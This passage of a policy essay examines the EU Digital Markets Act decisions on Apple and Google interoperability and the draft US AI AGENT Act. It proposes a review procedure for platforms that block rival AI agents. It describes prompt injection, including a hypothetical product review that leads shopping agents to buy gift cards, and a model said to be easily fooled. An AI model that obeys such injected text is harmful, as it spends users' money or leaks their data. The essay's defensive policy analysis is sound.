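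The Digital Markets Act uses a different test. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025), a platform may take measures that are "strictly necessary and proportionate" to protect the integrity of its operating system, hardware or features, but it has to justify them. A measure isn't strictly necessary if a milder one would work. For example, if refusing gift-card orders is enough to stop an attack, refusing grocery orders as well isn't strictly necessary.

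In the Apple case, the Commission read "integrity" narrowly. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for restricting access but had chosen integrity alone. Apple also couldn't restrict other companies merely because it didn't trust them, since nobody outside Apple could verify that judgement. The Commission later dismissed Apple's requests for waivers (Crofts, 2025, *Apple rails at EU regulator's rejection of interoperability waiver request*). Apple has challenged the order in court (MLex, *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA*).

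That reading prevents vague refusals, but it suits agents poorly, because an assistant that obeys an injected instruction could email someone's medical records to a stranger without harming the operating system. In the Google decision, the Commission cited "exceptional circumstances" and allowed eligibility conditions on privacy and security as well as integrity for five features. Wolters Kluwer considers this a contradiction, and notes that some conditions, such as keeping up with new vulnerabilities, come close to being a test of whether Google trusts the developer.

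The wider grounds for refusal are right for agents, but the Commission should have kept the requirement for evidence that outsiders can verify. A platform could then refuse an agent for leaking private data, but only if an independent tester could reproduce the leak.

The final decision also makes it harder for outsiders to monitor Google than the April draft would have. The draft would have required Google to supply public versions of all its progress reports. Under the final decision, Google must do this only for the final report on each feature, unless the Commission asks for others. Wolters Kluwer argues that rivals will have less chance to spot problems and complain, so the Commission will have to find more of the problems itself. The European Commission explains that the decision itself carries no fines, so punishing Google for ignoring it would require a separate case.

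Google has appealed to the EU's General Court, arguing that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks (Telecompaper, *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*). *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026) reported the challenge on 29 September. Google also says that Android is already open to other services (Euronews, *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'*, 2026). That may be true of ordinary apps, but the European Commission found that waking an assistant by voice and having it act in other apps were almost exclusively available to Gemini.

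An appeal doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court orders a suspension, so Google has to keep preparing to comply. The court could settle whether "integrity" covers harm to the user as well as to the phone. The Android decision is based on the interoperability duty. The court avoided ruling on that duty in an earlier case about Apple's status under the Act because it wasn't the basis of the decision Apple was challenging, according to SCL's *General Court backs Apple gatekeeper designation under the DMA*.

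The draft AI AGENT Act sets out a more detailed procedure for refusals. According to the U.S. Senate text, a platform must:

- set security and privacy standards that follow industry best practice and go no further than is reasonably necessary to address a threat
- file the standards with the FTC, which publishes them
- tell a rejected provider why its agent failed, and send the FTC a report, which becomes public after the removal of sensitive details
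- give the provider 14 days to meet the standards.

The 14 days are in square brackets, which means the drafters hadn't settled the number. The platform may keep the agent out during those 14 days. The provider can appeal, and the FTC may restore access if it finds the refusal "arbitrary, capricious, or not supported by the information submitted" by the platform.

Public standards and reports would make it much harder for a platform to invent a reason after refusing an agent. But the draft gives the FTC no deadline for deciding an appeal, and doesn't let the agent return in the meantime. The FTC would also judge the refusal partly on the platform's own explanation, without a clear duty to test the agent. And a platform that blocks an agent for "repeatedly" facilitating fraud can apparently avoid the report and the appeal, because those steps apply only to refusals under its published standards.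 The final law should apply one procedure to every refusal on security grounds.

### Whether access should wait for safety standards

Apple argues more broadly that regulators are opening phones to AI agents before anyone understands the risks. It lists prompt injection, leaked data and failures that spread from one agent to another, and says the draft left consent screens as users' only protection. Apple wants an agent built into the operating system to act as a go-between. A rival assistant would send this agent a request, such as to email someone or book a taxi, and the agent would check the request before carrying it out.

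The final decision partly addresses this criticism by adding certification and emergency suspension for the five restricted features. It doesn't clearly resolve Apple's complaint that Google had no way to cut off a company that misused the AI models installed on the phone. Those models are on the open list, so Google would have to rely on the Act's general exception for integrity.

Other critics want stricter conditions or more time. *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a briefing from the free-market think tank network EPICENTER, proposes opening ordinary app functions to everyone but reserving deep system access for products certified under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. The International Center for Law & Economics argued in the Apple case that platforms need longer to design and test secure connections.

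EPICENTER's proposal has the advantage that Google wouldn't write the standard. But the Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements are due to apply only from December 2027, four months after Google's deadline for Android, and the makers of most products may assess their own compliance. The Act's general security requirements set no minimum level of resistance to prompt injection. More time is worth granting when a platform can name the part that isn't ready. An open-ended delay would give the platform a reason to work slowly, and Bruegel (2026), an economics think tank, notes that ordinary competition cases can take a decade to produce a remedy.

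The best reply to all three critics is that Gemini already has these features. It reads strangers' messages and web pages like any other assistant, and in the public competition described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most easily fooled of 13 models. That model is old, but its successors face the same kind of attack. If deep access is too dangerous without agreed standards, Google should withdraw it from Gemini until those standards exist. If it is safe enough for Gemini, a rival that does as well on the same tests should have it too.

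Admitting more companies still carries risk. Every additional provider has servers that a thief can break into. A criminal can also start a company to get access, but can't pose as Google to Google's own operating system. Outside providers therefore need the identity and company checks that open banking uses, in addition to the tests that Gemini should take too.

Apple's go-between could stop some harmful requests, such as one to send a whole mailbox to an unknown address. But it would also see what rivals' customers asked for, and a rival could never do more than the platform's agent allowed. If the go-between were itself a language model that read untrusted text, an attacker could try to fool it too. A simpler version would check each request against fixed rules, such as the user's list of permitted recipients, and apply the same rules to the platform's own assistant. Apple has a commercial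 interest in a more restrictive design, and has separately asked lawmakers to repeal or completely overhaul the interoperability duty.

A mandate can start with existing tests and replace them as better ones appear. If the official tests aren't ready by the date set for access, agents should start with low spending limits rather than wait.

### A procedure for a disputed refusal

A platform needs to be able to block an agent within minutes, before it has gathered all the evidence. The mandate should then make it prove its case within days:

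1. **Suspension.** The platform may suspend an agent immediately if it has evidence of serious harm. Within 24 hours it must reduce the suspension to the narrowest one that stops the harm.
2. **Report.** Within the same 24 hours, it sends its evidence to the provider and an independent reviewer.
3. **First decision.** The suspension lapses after three days unless the reviewer extends it.
4. **Tests.** The provider tries to fix the problem, and the reviewer tests both its agent and the platform's own.
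5. **Final decision.** The reviewer decides within 14 days of the suspension. If it misses the deadline, the agent returns with a low spending limit.

The report should include the orders or messages involved, the text the agent had read, the agent's version number, how many other agents read the same text, and what they did. The platform must also explain why a narrower measure wouldn't work. It can show details of an unfixed weakness only to the reviewer, so that a rival doesn't learn how to attack the platform.

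A public regulator should appoint the reviewer, who needs security engineers and the power to demand logs. Platforms and agent providers could fund the work through a levy, so neither side chooses or pays the person judging a particular case. Either side could appeal to a court, but the reviewer's decision would apply until the court ruled. The WhatsApp order shows that a regulator can restore access before an investigation ends. But the Commission took at least four months to issue it, and an agent provider could lose most of its customers in that time.

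Suppose the provider of Maya's agent has 10,000 customers. On Monday 7 December, 1,000 of their agents read the review that tells assistants to buy gift cards, and 30 try to buy them. The platform refuses 29 of these attempts, including the one by Maya's agent, because those customers had allowed only groceries. The remaining customer, who had set no category limit, loses £285. The platform removes the review and blocks the agent for all 10,000 customers.

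Blocking the agent completely is reasonable for the first few hours, because the platform doesn't know how many other reviews contain the attack. By Tuesday the platform has searched for copies and found none. It could now protect customers by refusing only this agent's gift-card orders, so it has to allow the agent's grocery orders.

The single loss says very little about whether this agent is worse than others. On the earlier estimate, a provider of this size would have about 52 bad orders in 90 days. The 30 attempts are better evidence, but the reviewer needs something to compare them with, and therefore shows the same review to the platform's own assistant 1,000 times in test accounts:

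| What the platform's assistant does | What the reviewer should conclude |
|---|---|
| Tries to buy gift cards 26 times | The difference from 30 could easily be chance. Any restriction should apply to both agents |
| Tries to buy gift cards twice | The outside agent is much weaker against this attack. The gift-card ban should stay until the provider fixes it |

The reviewer should repeat the test with differently worded attacks before judging the agent as a whole.

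On Thursday 10 December the reviewer extends the gift-card ban and confirms that grocery orders may continue. The provider submits a corrected version the following week. If it passes, the reviewer lifts the ban by Monday 21 December. Maya's groceries arrive a day late. Under the draft Act, the platform could have kept her agent out for the whole 14 days, and longer if the provider had to appeal.

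Some incidents would justify keeping the complete block. If a thief has stolen the provider's signing keys, the platform can't tell genuine orders from false ones, and no narrower measure would protect customers. Keeping the block would also be justified if the provider refuses to hand over its logs, because the reviewer then can't work out what the agent might do next.

A platform that keeps a block in place without evidence should compensate the provider for lost business, and repeat offenders should also pay a fine. A platform shouldn't have to pay for an honest mistake in the first 24 hours of a block, because it might then hesitate to stop a real attack.
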